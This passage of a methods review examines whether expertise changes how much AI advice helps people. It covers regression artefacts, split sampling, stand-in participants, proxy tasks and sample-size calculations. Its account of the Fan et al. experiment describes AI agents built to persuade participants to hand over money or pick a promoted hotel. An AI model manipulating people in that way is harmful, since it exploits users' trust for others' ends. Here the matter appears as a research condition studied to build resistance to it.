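The senior readers in the first study could not have gained as much as the juniors did, because an AUC cannot exceed 1. Oda and colleagues suggested two reasons for the residents' small gain in the second study. The residents differed more from one another, which made any improvement harder to detect, and their main problem was false alarms, whereas the AI mostly helped readers find growths they had missed. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that inexperienced readers in another study gained the most because they found growths they had missed.

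A result that is significant for one group but not for the other does not show that the groups differ. In the second study, the residents gained 0.018 and the certified radiologists gained 0.035, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a small study.

Pooling results helps only a little. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies of cancer imaging, 13 of which had usable results for readers with different amounts of experience. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers found:

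| Experience | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% | 77% | 14 points |
| 10 years or more | 77% | 85% | 8 points |

These results suggest that AI helps less experienced readers more, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it can help juniors catch up. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the least experienced group's 62% has a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 77%, many studies had a single reader at a given level, and the three rows draw on different sets of studies. The pattern also doesn't hold for specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom readers correctly cleared. Specificity rose by 10 points in the middle group, 5 points among the most experienced readers, and 3 points among the least experienced.

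Some of the disagreement is to be expected even if experts and novices treat advice in exactly the same way. Suppose that people switch to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, s, whether the AI is right or wrong. Each switch corrects a mistake if the AI was right and the person wrong, and introduces one if it was the other way round. The change in accuracy is then

gain = s × (AI accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

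If the AI is right 80% of the time and everyone switches to its answer in half of disagreements, a novice who is right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points in accuracy, while an expert who is right 90% of the time loses 5. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the novice gains 17.5 points and the expert gains 2.5. A larger gain among novices therefore doesn't show that they use advice better. These figures assume that people are as likely to switch when the AI is wrong as when it is right, so experts can avoid the loss if they recognise which advice is wrong.

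Studies of other kinds of work disagree in a similar way. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* summarises studies in which AI helped the least experienced workers most, as in customer support, and others in which it increased the lead of experienced people. In one study, software developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. One of the cited studies suggests that AI narrows differences in skill under a tight deadline and widens them when there is no time limit.

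### Why weak performers can seem to gain most

Comparisons based on test scores are also subject to regression to the mean. A score depends partly on skill and partly on luck. People with very low scores have, on average, had bad luck as well as low skill, so they will usually score higher the next time. If they use AI that time, researchers can easily mistake this improvement for an effect of the AI.

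Suppose that a large group of doctors takes a test without AI and another one with it. Their true skill has a variance of 16, and luck on each test adds a variance of 9, so the variance of their unassisted scores is 25. The average unassisted score is 70, and AI adds exactly 5 points to everyone's score. Since 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in scores comes from skill, a doctor who scores 10 points below average is on average only 6.4 points below average in skill:

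| Unassisted score | Average true skill | Average score with AI | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63.6 | 68.6 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 70 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 76.4 | 81.4 | 1.4 | 5 |

The weakest doctors appear to gain six times as much as the strongest, although AI helped them all equally. The same thing happens in a regression, which fits a straight line to the gains. A doctor's apparent gain is

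gain = 5 + luck with AI − luck without AI

Luck without AI is also part of the unassisted score, but with the opposite sign. The covariance between the gain and the unassisted score is therefore −9, and the slope of the line is

−9 / (16 + 9) = −0.36

Each extra point on the unassisted test appears to reduce the gain from AI by 0.36 points, although the true reduction is zero. A longer test would shrink this error because luck averages out over more cases. Adding participants would only make the false slope look more certain.

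This problem arises when researchers use the same unassisted answers to measure both skill and gain. It can't explain the differences between junior and senior readers in the reviews, because researchers grouped those readers by job title or years of experience.

### Measuring skill and gain on separate cases

Yu and colleagues showed how much this matters by analysing their data both ways. They first used all the cases to measure each radiologist's unassisted error and also the gain from AI. The slope was 0.357 and highly significant, which suggested that weaker radiologists gained more. (It is positive because they measured errors, so a higher number means a weaker radiologist. Its closeness to the 0.36 in the invented example is a coincidence.)

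They then repeated the analysis with a method called split sampling, which uses separate cases for the two measurements:

1. Set aside one case that the radiologist read without AI.
2. Calculate the radiologist's average error on all the other cases read without AI. This is the measure of skill.
3. Take the error on the set-aside case and subtract the radiologist's error with AI. This is the measure of gain.
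4. Repeat for every case and every radiologist, and fit a line to the results.

If a radiologist happens to misread the set-aside case, the apparent gain still goes up, but the measure of skill stays the same, so the same luck no longer affects both. In the invented example, the covariance would change from −9 to zero, and the slope would also become zero.

With separate cases, the slope for all 15 tasks combined was no longer distinguishable from zero. The change is easy to see when the results are arranged in five bands, from the lowest unassisted error to the highest. Positive numbers mean that errors fell with AI:

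| Unassisted error | Gain measured on the same cases | Gain measured on separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Highest | 0.4 | −0.4 |

In the middle column, AI seems to hurt the best radiologists and help nearly everyone else. In the last column, most of that apparent harm disappears, and the weakest radiologists no longer benefit. When the 15 tasks were analyzed separately, weaker radiologists did seem to benefit more on three of them, but none of these results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tasks tested.

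Split sampling leaves a smaller distortion, because the measure of skill still contains some luck, which makes any real relationship look flatter than it is. In the invented example, a true slope of −0.5 would appear as about −0.32. Yu and colleagues also adjusted for this flattening, so it does not explain why they found no clear relationship.

Radiologists who made smaller errors without AI generally also made smaller errors with it. A radiologist's unassisted skill therefore predicts the quality of their final decisions fairly well, but it hardly predicts how much AI will improve those decisions.

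### Which differences are well supported

The best-supported difference is that people with more skill in the task make more accurate decisions with AI advice. Gaube and colleagues found this when comparing specialties, and Yu and colleagues found it within a single specialty. More skilled people are more accurate even when the advice is wrong, but radiologists were still right in only about half of those cases.

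Moderate evidence suggests that people who consider themselves experts are less willing to change their answers. The abstention experiment shows this clearly for self-rated financial skill, and the investment experiment suggests the same. The radiologists fit the pattern less well, since their accuracy depended on the advice about as much as the other physicians' did. This may be because the financial participants had committed to an answer before the AI disagreed, whereas the radiologists saw the advice along with the X-ray and had no earlier answer to defend. No experiment here varied both expertise and the timing of the advice, so this explanation remains a guess.

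The evidence does not support a general rule that novices gain most from AI. They probably gain more when the AI is much better than they are and they are willing to follow it, because they have more mistakes to correct. Among qualified radiologists, however, years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools poorly predict who will benefit. Unassisted skill is also a poor predictor when researchers measure it on separate cases. The evidence that experts think less of AI advice is even weaker. It comes mainly from the radiologists' ratings, which did not differ reliably from the other physicians' ratings and had no visible effect on the radiologists' diagnoses.

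## Why test several levels of expertise, and when stand-ins will do

If AI advice affected everyone in the same way, researchers could test whoever was cheapest to recruit. Lai and colleagues doubt that it does, so they recommend testing people with the right expertise, or even several levels of it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A study's conclusion is about some target population.
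2. The effect of AI advice can depend on expertise.
3. Results from one level of expertise do not show whether the effect is larger, smaller or reversed at another.
4. Researchers should therefore test the level found in the target population, or several levels.

### The three premises

Some experiments have no particular target population, because the researchers only want to know whether something can happen. If students follow plainly wrong advice, that shows some people do, whatever the students know about the subject. More often, researchers have a target population but don't state it. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 127 articles on human-AI decisions and found that researchers gave weak reasons for their choice of task. One team picked a task because its field had plenty of datasets, and another because earlier studies had used it. Researchers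 who choose bail decisions because the data is available may not intend any claim about judges, but many readers will assume one.

One clear case is enough to show that the effect can depend on expertise. In the abstention experiment, withholding some advice made self-rated financial experts more willing to accept later advice, but it did not do so for other people. The aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues is a less obvious case. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Among members of the public of similar age and education, the rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). A rough calculation from these rates suggests that chance would rarely produce such a difference between the groups, although they differed in more than expertise. A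 researcher who tested only the public might have dropped the description as useless.

If the effect were the same at every level of expertise, one cheap sample would be enough to measure it. Researchers would still have to specify which effect they mean, because experts and novices who switch to the AI's answer equally often do not gain equally in accuracy.

Testing one group doesn't show how the result would differ at other levels of expertise. Researchers can sometimes calculate experts' gain from AI advice without testing them, if they know how often experts are right without AI and how often they switch answers after correct and after wrong advice. Existing records might supply the first figure, but the switching rates usually have to come from experts who have seen the advice, so researchers usually still need to test experts.

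A team that builds software for radiologists can test only radiologists. Testing several levels of expertise is useful when the users will differ in expertise, or when nobody yet knows who the users will be.

### A gain that disappears in the workplace

Suppose that AI advice raises novices' accuracy by 12 percentage points and lowers experts' accuracy by 3. If experts are a share p of the people who decide, the average change in accuracy is

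12 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 12 − 15p

A study in which 90% of participants are novices finds an average gain of 10.5 points. An employer buys the system because of this result, but 80% of its staff are experts, and it gains nothing:

| Group | Share of experts | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Study sample | 10% | +10.5 points |
| Evenly mixed office | 50% | +4.5 points |
| The employer's staff | 80% | 0 |
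| Specialist department | 100% | −3 points |

The study's figure is correct for its own sample. The employer's mistake was to apply it to a different mix of people.

AI advice can make novices more accurate and experts less accurate even when both groups behave in ordinary ways. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 80% of cases, novices in 60% and experts in 90%. If the novices switch to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy rises by 0.6 × (80 − 60) = 12 percentage points. If the experts do the same in only 30% of disagreements, their accuracy falls by 0.3 × (90 − 80) = 3 points. The experts lose accuracy despite switching less often because the AI is less accurate than they are.

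Many experiments compare two ways of presenting advice, and those comparisons can reverse too. If a second interface halved both switching rates, novices would gain 6 points instead of 12, and experts would lose 1.5 instead of 3. The first interface would therefore look better in an experiment on novices and worse in one on experts. On these assumptions, the reversal happens whenever the AI is more accurate than novices and less accurate than experts.

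Now suppose the study had included no experts. The researchers would know that novices contribute 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points to the change in the employer's accuracy, but not what experts contribute. Experts who are right in 90% of cases can gain at most 10 points, and they would lose at most 10 if the worst they could do was copy the AI every time. The employer's accuracy could therefore change by anything from −5.6 to +10.4 points, so the study would not show whether the system raised or lowered it.

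### Reweighting results for another population

When researchers publish results for each level, readers can calculate the average for a new population:

1. Take the effect at each level from the experiment.
2. Find out what share of decisions each level makes in the new population.
3. Multiply each effect by its share and add the results.

Experts' share of decisions can differ from their share of the staff. If each novice on the employer's staff handles twice as many cases as each expert, experts make 80 of every 120 decisions, and the employer gains 2 points instead of nothing. Results by level also suggest options that an average would not, such as showing the advice only to novices, which could gain the employer 2.4 points overall if caseloads are equal.

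Reweighting can't supply results for a level that nobody tested. It also depends on several assumptions:

- People at a given level respond at work as they did in the study. Online novices may behave differently from trainees who expect a supervisor to check their files. If trainees gained only 5 points, the employer would lose 1.4 points overall.
- "Expert" means the same in both places. If the study used self-ratings and the employer uses job titles, the shares and the effects belong to different groups.
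- The cases and the AI system stay the same. With an AI that was right in 95% of cases and the same switching rates, experts would gain 1.5 points instead of losing 3.
- The estimate for each level is reasonably precise. In a sample of 200 people with 90% novices, only 20 are experts, yet experts account for 80% of the employer's staff. If their true change were a gain of 2 points, the employer would gain 4.

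The assumption that participants behave as people with the same level of expertise would at work is the hardest to check, because the two groups can still differ in their motives or their familiarity with the software. Reweighting corrects for the mix of expertise, but not for these other differences.

### Who takes part now

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices. The experiments averaged about 309 participants. In 45% of them, the task was unrelated to participants' expertise, and about half of the papers acknowledged such limits.

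Novices took part in about 91% of the experiments, but the task and the participants were mismatched in only half as many. So in roughly half of the experiments with novices, the task had something to do with what they knew. The mismatch is a real problem, but a smaller one than the number of novice samples suggests. Most of the 22 papers come from human-computer interaction research, so we can also infer little from the count about experiments in medical journals, where doctors often take part.

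Salimzadeh and colleagues counted the separate pieces of information that a participant had to process in each task, using articles from 2019 to 2022. A defendant's profile with seven facts and an AI prediction, for example, scores 8. About a third of the tasks scored below 5, and more than 93% of these simple tasks had low stakes and needed no domain knowledge.

Online workers are suitable participants for such tasks. However, many of the simple tasks were artificial yes-or-no decisions that had no clear use outside the laboratory and resembled no decision that a professional makes. A task's score also doesn't show whether the task needs expertise. A clinical decision about a child and a judgement about the nutrients in a meal received the same score, but only the clinical decision requires extensive training.

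### The case for stand-ins

Professionals can be hard to recruit even when paying them costs little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) ran the same experiment on lay people and doctors, recruiting both through Prolific. Lay participants earned $1 and doctors $2, plus 10 cents for each correct decision out of 30, so a doctor could earn at most $5. But Prolific had too few doctors, so the researchers tested 20 per condition, compared with 30 lay people, and gave up on testing doctors with an overconfident AI system. They also discarded data from anyone who scored close to chance before seeing the advice, in case they had lied about being doctors.

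Large samples of stand-ins give precise estimates, and whether the precision is worth having depends on how much the stand-ins differ from the target population. Suppose that a team can afford either 300 lay people or 30 experts, and that individual gains from AI have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average gain is 15/√300 = 0.9 points for the lay sample and 15/√30 = 2.7 points for the experts. If the true effects on the two groups differ by d points, the lay sample's typical error as an estimate of the experts' gain is

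√(0.9² + d²)

This is smaller than 2.7 if d is below about 2.6 points. With the 15-point difference in the workplace example, 30 experts would be far better than 300 lay people. But researchers rarely know d before they have tested both groups.

Stand-ins also give researchers more control. On an unfamiliar task, participants start with similar knowledge, so differences between interfaces are easier to see. Researchers can also choose material that suits lay participants. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, selected 39 school science questions that were hard to answer but free of jargon.

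For everyday decisions, such as buying a used car or choosing a meal, lay people are the target population rather than stand-ins. If the product were an app for people who want to eat less fat, testing only dietitians would be a mistake.

### Choosing stand-ins by what they know

Suresh and colleagues propose choosing stand-ins who share the knowledge the decision requires. If researchers can't recruit enough doctors for a study of diagnosis, they could use residents or medical students, who share the doctors' formal knowledge of medicine. Suresh and colleagues also warn that a study of explanations for loan decisions may be unrealistic if its participants lack relevant personal knowledge of the milieu. Business students, for example, might know how credit scoring works but still be poor stand-ins for applicants whom banks have repeatedly turned down.

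This rule is more useful than a general preference for professionals because it requires researchers to say what the stand-ins need to know. It works only to the extent that cases depend on knowledge the stand-ins share with the real decision-makers. A resident may be a good stand-in for a senior radiologist on images that a textbook covers, but a poor one on skin folds, which take years of practice to recognise. Medical students have even less of that practice. Suresh and colleagues offer the rule as an application of their framework and do not test it. Researchers could test it by including a small group of real decision-makers and checking whether the stand-ins make the same kinds of mistakes.

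In the aircraft experiment, for example, Kahn and colleagues used cadets as stand-ins for army officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Cadets share some of an officer's formal and practical training, and many will become officers, but they lack experience of command. Kahn and colleagues accept that mid-career officers could be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

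Cadets may still be better stand-ins than civilians of the same age. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. The difference may partly reflect the three years between the surveys, but it is another reason not to assume that students are interchangeable.

### When the task is a stand-in too

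Lay participants often can't do a professional's task, so researchers may give them a proxy task, which replaces the real decision with something simpler, such as predicting what the AI will answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a proxy task hold for the real one.

Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify its fat content as above a given percentage. In the real task, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone who received explanations saw two kinds, one showing four meals that the AI classed as similar and the other listing the ingredients it had recognised. The AI was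 correct about 75% of the time.

| Measure | Proxy task, similar meals | Proxy task, ingredients | Real task, similar meals | Real task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task, predicting the AI's answers, preferred the similar meals, while people who made the decisions preferred the ingredients. The proxy task also didn't reveal the most important difference, which was that when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants in the real task were right 15 percentage points more often with similar meals than with ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy task might have chosen the similar meals because people preferred them, without knowing that they were also the safer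 option.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could ignore them. Their smaller study fits this account. They asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud, which also makes people pay attention. Eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had.

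Suresh and colleagues cite this work as a warning about stand-in people as well as stand-in tasks, which goes further than the evidence. Both online samples came from Mechanical Turk, so the experiments varied the task but not the type of participant. They are still relevant to expertise, because researchers who replace doctors with online workers may have to replace the diagnostic task as well. The problem is not universal, though, since only 14% of the studies reviewed by Salimzadeh and colleagues asked people to predict the model's behaviour.

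### Experiments on both lay people and professionals

The best way to find out whether stand-ins are adequate is to test them and the professionals with the same design. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, lay people answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. As in the hotel-review experiment, participants answered each of the 30 problems before and after seeing the AI's advice, which included its confidence as a percentage. Unlike in that experiment, they then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

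In both groups, people with more trust switched to the AI's answer more often on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. (These figures cover only cases in which the doctor and the AI first disagreed.)

The researchers then adjusted the advice to the participant's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In both groups, the first adjustment reduced under-reliance, the second reduced over-reliance, and using the two together gave the most accurate decisions. In this respect the lay participants were good stand-ins. The agreement is more impressive because the two groups also did different tasks.

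Explanations that appeared every time affected lay people and doctors differently. When trust was low, constant supporting explanations led lay people to reject more correct advice from an AI with accurate confidence ratings, but they reduced doctors' inappropriate reliance. Across all levels of trust, however, constant explanations made doctors less accurate. This may be because doctors were right in 74% of cases without AI, slightly more often than the AI itself (71%), so accepting more advice regardless of its quality would tend to lower their accuracy. Lay people were right in 67% of cases without AI. But the lay people answered science questions while the doctors made diagnoses, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether expertise or the task caused the difference.

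A set of experiments in the Netherlands kept the task much closer to constant. Citizens, and later civil servants, read a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. Neither group showed automation bias, defined as following the algorithm more than the expert. But citizens were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually alert to discrimination. In this design, citizens were therefore adequate stand-ins for civil servants when testing for automation bias, but misleading ones when testing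 whether stereotypes affect which predictions people follow.

### When one level is enough

Researchers can reasonably test a single level of expertise in the following cases:

- The target population has one level, and the participants come from it. An experiment on software for chest radiologists doesn't need a group of students.
- The researchers claim only that an effect can occur. They then have to avoid saying how large it is among other people.
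- The task leaves no room for expertise, as in a game with rules invented for the experiment. A few people with relevant experience can try it without AI first, to check that they do no better than anyone else.
- Earlier experiments found similar effects at different levels, with the same task and the same measure. Their estimates must be precise enough to rule out a difference that would matter, which a non-significant result from 20 doctors doesn't do.
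- The experiment is a trial run. Lay people can find confusing instructions before the researchers use up the time of scarce professionals.

Wrong advice that misleads experts may not mislead novices, because expertise may sometimes make people easier to mislead. In the chest X-ray experiments, radiologists and less specialised doctors both did much worse with wrong advice, which suggests that results from experts can apply to novices. But in Ehsan and colleagues' robot experiment, students on an AI course found unlabelled numbers more understandable than people with no AI training did, although the numbers didn't explain the robot's moves. A team that tested only the students could have wrongly concluded that everyone would find the numbers that understandable.

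## How to design and analyse an experiment that varies expertise

Researchers can assign AI advice at random, but most participants arrive with their expertise already formed. This limits what a comparison of experts and novices can prove. The comparison also needs far more participants than a test of whether AI advice helps.

### Separate groups or a continuous score

Researchers can recruit separate groups, called strata, or recruit one broad sample and give each person an expertise score. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers, who faced the same tutoring decisions with the same kinds of AI help. When the AI gave only a suggestion and that suggestion was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and Prolific workers 75.5%. Recruiting by stratum guarantees enough experts, but the group name doesn't capture differences among the tutors.

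A continuous score keeps those differences. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues averaged three questions about familiarity with AI and standardised the result, so that a score of 1 meant one standard deviation above the average participant. A continuous score works well only if participants vary enough in expertise. If the outcome changes steadily with expertise, doubling the spread of expertise halves the standard error of the estimated trend (the typical size of its chance error), as quadrupling the number of participants would.

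Many researchers collect a continuous score and then split the sample at the median into "experts" and "novices". This discards information, because someone just above the median counts the same as the best person in the sample. If scores follow a bell curve and the outcome changes steadily with expertise, the split shrinks the correlation between them to about 80% (√(2/π)) of its true size. The required sample grows by a factor of π/2, so a study that needed 200 people would need about 314.

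A median split can also hide a curve completely. Suppose that people in the middle of the scale switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time and people at both ends switch 20% of the time. The two halves of the sample will have the same average, and expertise will appear not to matter. Horowitz and Kahn found a curve of this kind in their aircraft experiment. The median also varies between samples, so a radiologist with seven years of experience could be an expert in one study and a novice in the next.

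It is usually best to recruit participants by stratum and also measure skill within each stratum. The strata ensure a wide range of expertise, and the scores show whether the groups differ in the relevant skill and how much they overlap.

### Crossing domain and ML expertise

To find out whether domain and ML expertise work together, researchers need people with both, people with neither and people with only one. This is a two-by-two design. The table gives invented gains in accuracy from AI advice on X-rays, in percentage points:

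| | Little ML expertise | Much ML expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Little domain expertise | Online worker: +8 | Data scientist: +9 |
| Much domain expertise | Radiologist: +1 | Radiologist who trains image classifiers: +5 |

Here ML expertise adds 1 point for people who can't read an X-ray and 4 points for people who can. That would make sense if knowing how a model fails is useful mainly to someone who can check the image. Without the bottom-right cell, a researcher would have to assume that ML expertise adds the same amount for everyone, and would predict a gain of 2 points instead of 5 for radiologists with ML expertise.

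The cell for people with both kinds of expertise is also the hardest to fill, because each kind takes years to acquire and few people acquire both. Radiologists who have both are not typical of their profession, and some may have helped to build the kind of system under test. The cell for people with neither kind is easy to fill with online workers if they only need to have never built a model. It is much harder to fill if they must also have little experience of using AI, since over 95% of the online sample in the study by Truss and colleagues used AI at least weekly.

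Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, came close to a crossed design. They interviewed 39 people in three groups: 13 mushroom experts, students with strong data-analysis skills, and students of social sciences and humanities. All participants thought aloud while they tried to interpret slides explaining how a model separated edible from poisonous mushrooms. The slides used charts, rules and examples of changes that would reverse a prediction.

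The three groups commented on different things. The data-literate students commented more often on whether the charts were comprehensible, but also expressed more confusion. The other students talked more about colours and layout, and more often called the material useless. All the experts objected that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, which the charts did not identify. Some stopped interpreting the charts and talked about mushroom biology instead, either because they could not read the charts or because they thought the data worthless for this purpose. Ten of the 13 experts also offered theories about how the model worked or how better data could improve it.

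These interviews are good evidence that domain experts can find faults in the data that other people miss. They can't show how domain and data expertise combine, because the experts varied in data literacy and the researchers did not divide them by it. Bobek and colleagues also interviewed the students in person and the experts by video call, so the groups differed in more than expertise. Nobody in either group made decisions with the model's advice.

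### What random assignment can show

Suppose 100 radiologists and 100 online workers take part, and a computer randomly assigns half of each group to work with AI. The radiologists with and without AI then differ only by chance in other respects, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of AI's effect on these radiologists. The same is true of the online workers.

The computer should make the assignments separately within each stratum. If the researchers instead tossed a coin for each of 20 experts, there would be about a 12% chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6. The estimate would still be unbiased but less precise, and losing precision usually matters most in the expert group.

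Suppose that AI raises the online workers' accuracy by 12 points and the radiologists' by 2. Both estimates are sound, but the 10-point difference between them may not be an effect of expertise. The experiment did not randomly assign expertise, and the radiologists are also older, earn more and have different reasons for taking part. Any of these differences could change how people use advice.

How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to know. If a hospital is choosing which staff should get the software, it needs to know only who benefits, not why. But if it wants to train its emergency physicians to read X-rays, and expects the training to make them respond to AI as radiologists do, it is relying on a causal claim that the experiment did not test.

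Researchers can record differences such as age and pay and adjust for them, provided the analysis allows each one to change the effect of AI as well as overall accuracy. But they can adjust only for what they measured, and only where the groups overlap. If every radiologist is over 30 and every online worker is under 25, no adjustment can separate the effect of age from that of training. Some differences also result from expertise. If training makes people more confident, adjusting for confidence would remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

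A better design compares the same people on cases where they are experts and cases where they are less expert. Chest specialists and bone specialists could each read chest and wrist X-rays, with AI advice on a random half of the cases. If AI helps chest specialists less on chests and bone specialists less on wrists, neither general differences in age or motivation nor the difficulty of one kind of image can easily explain the pattern. However, this design only compares specialists, so it provides little evidence about people with no medical training.

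### Assigning knowledge about AI

Some ML knowledge takes only minutes to teach, so researchers can randomly assign participants to learn it. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how such teaching affects lay people's reliance on ML models, and *Knowing About Knowing* cites their work as evidence that AI literacy affects trust and reliance. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Cao and colleagues showed people five three-minute videos on how AI works and on good and bad ways to use ChatGPT. These people knew more about AI and felt more capable of using it than a control group that spent the same amount of time on other material.

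Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, went further and measured what people did after the training. They recruited 313 American adults through Prolific and analysed data from 274. The experiment had these steps:

1. A computer assigned each person to an interactive tutorial or an 11-minute video on the history of AI.
2. In the tutorial, participants played the part of a large language model in training. They predicted the next word, then imitated model answers, then chose between two acceptable answers according to which would earn the higher reward.
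3. Everyone rated their own AI literacy on ten items.
4. Everyone then dealt with one of three AI agents, again chosen at random. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no stated purpose, and one recommended hotels while promoting a "featured" option.

The tutorial group rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. The tutorial group's odds of being persuaded, meaning that they paid or chose the promoted hotel, were 42% lower. If half of the video group had been persuaded, the equivalent figure for the tutorial group would be about 37%. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96), but random assignment makes it much stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation between persuasion and an AI-literacy scale would be.

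It is less clear which part of the tutorial worked. The lessons included examples of manipulation and of the emotional appeals that language models use, so participants may have learned to resist persuasion without learning much about ML. The experiment also measured persuasion rather than accuracy, and someone who refuses to give to a charity has not corrected a mistake. A general reluctance to do what an AI suggests would lower persuasion but increase under-reliance. To test appropriate reliance, researchers would have to follow the same tutorial with a task in which some of the AI's advice is right and some is wrong.

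Fan and colleagues also report that, among people who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the agent with no stated purpose ($43.18 compared with $60.82). The tutorial may have taught people to distinguish between the two requests. But it also changed who paid, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups of payers are comparable.

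Other ways of assigning training are weaker. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, class schedules determined which students attended the AI-literacy workshop. The groups gave similar answers about generative AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure science ability, so one group may have been better at science. The test also came only two days after the workshop, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

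Assigned training can help fill the difficult cell of the two-by-two design, people with both domain and ML expertise. Researchers could recruit radiologists with little ML expertise, teach a random half of them how image classifiers fail, and do the same with lay people. They could then estimate the causal effect of the lesson in both groups. But a short lesson provides only some ML knowledge, and its effect may differ from that of years spent building models.

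Domain expertise is much harder to assign, because researchers can't train a random half of their participants as radiologists. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) used tutorials to teach online workers to tell deceptive text from genuine text. The tutorials helped, but only to a limited extent compared with the machine's performance. One participant found that the training drew attention to nuances of language, while another couldn't understand why particular words were signs of deception. Tutorials can teach rules, but people need long practice to build up a memory of earlier cases and learn to recognise exceptions.

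Researchers can invent a task, such as classifying imaginary animals, and give a random half of the participants several hours of practice. This assigns domain skill, but people with so little practice represent professionals poorly. Researchers can also assign the feeling of expertise separately from the skill, as Hood did with tips for film executives.

### How many participants the comparison needs

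Even a well-designed comparison between strata is imprecise. Suppose that N people take part, half with AI and half without, and that their scores have a standard deviation of σ within each condition. The standard error of the overall effect of AI is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the same people into two equal strata. Each has only N/2 people, so the standard error of the effect within a stratum is 2σ/√(N/2), or about 2.83σ/√N. To compare the strata, researchers subtract one effect from the other, and the errors of both add up:

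√(8σ²/N + 8σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

If half the participants are experts and half are novices, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is twice the standard error of the overall effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself. Detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

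Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expect. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. For an overall effect of 0.4 standard deviations, that gives

N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.4)² = 196

The table keeps the average effect at 0.4 and changes only the difference between the strata:

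| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 196 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3,136 |

A study with just enough people to detect the overall effect could therefore detect a difference only if AI did nothing for one of the groups. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants. A study of that size with two equal strata has about a 42% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 and a 14% chance of detecting one of 0.2. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 0.45, more than twice the true difference.

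Experts are rarely half of the sample, and a smaller share means the study needs more participants. If experts are only 10% of the sample, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 2,180 people, compared with 784 for an even split. Adding novices without adding experts soon stops helping. With 30 experts, 15 of whom work with AI, the estimated effect of AI on experts has a standard error of 0.37 standard deviations. Even with a million novices, the study would have 80% power only for differences larger than about one standard deviation.

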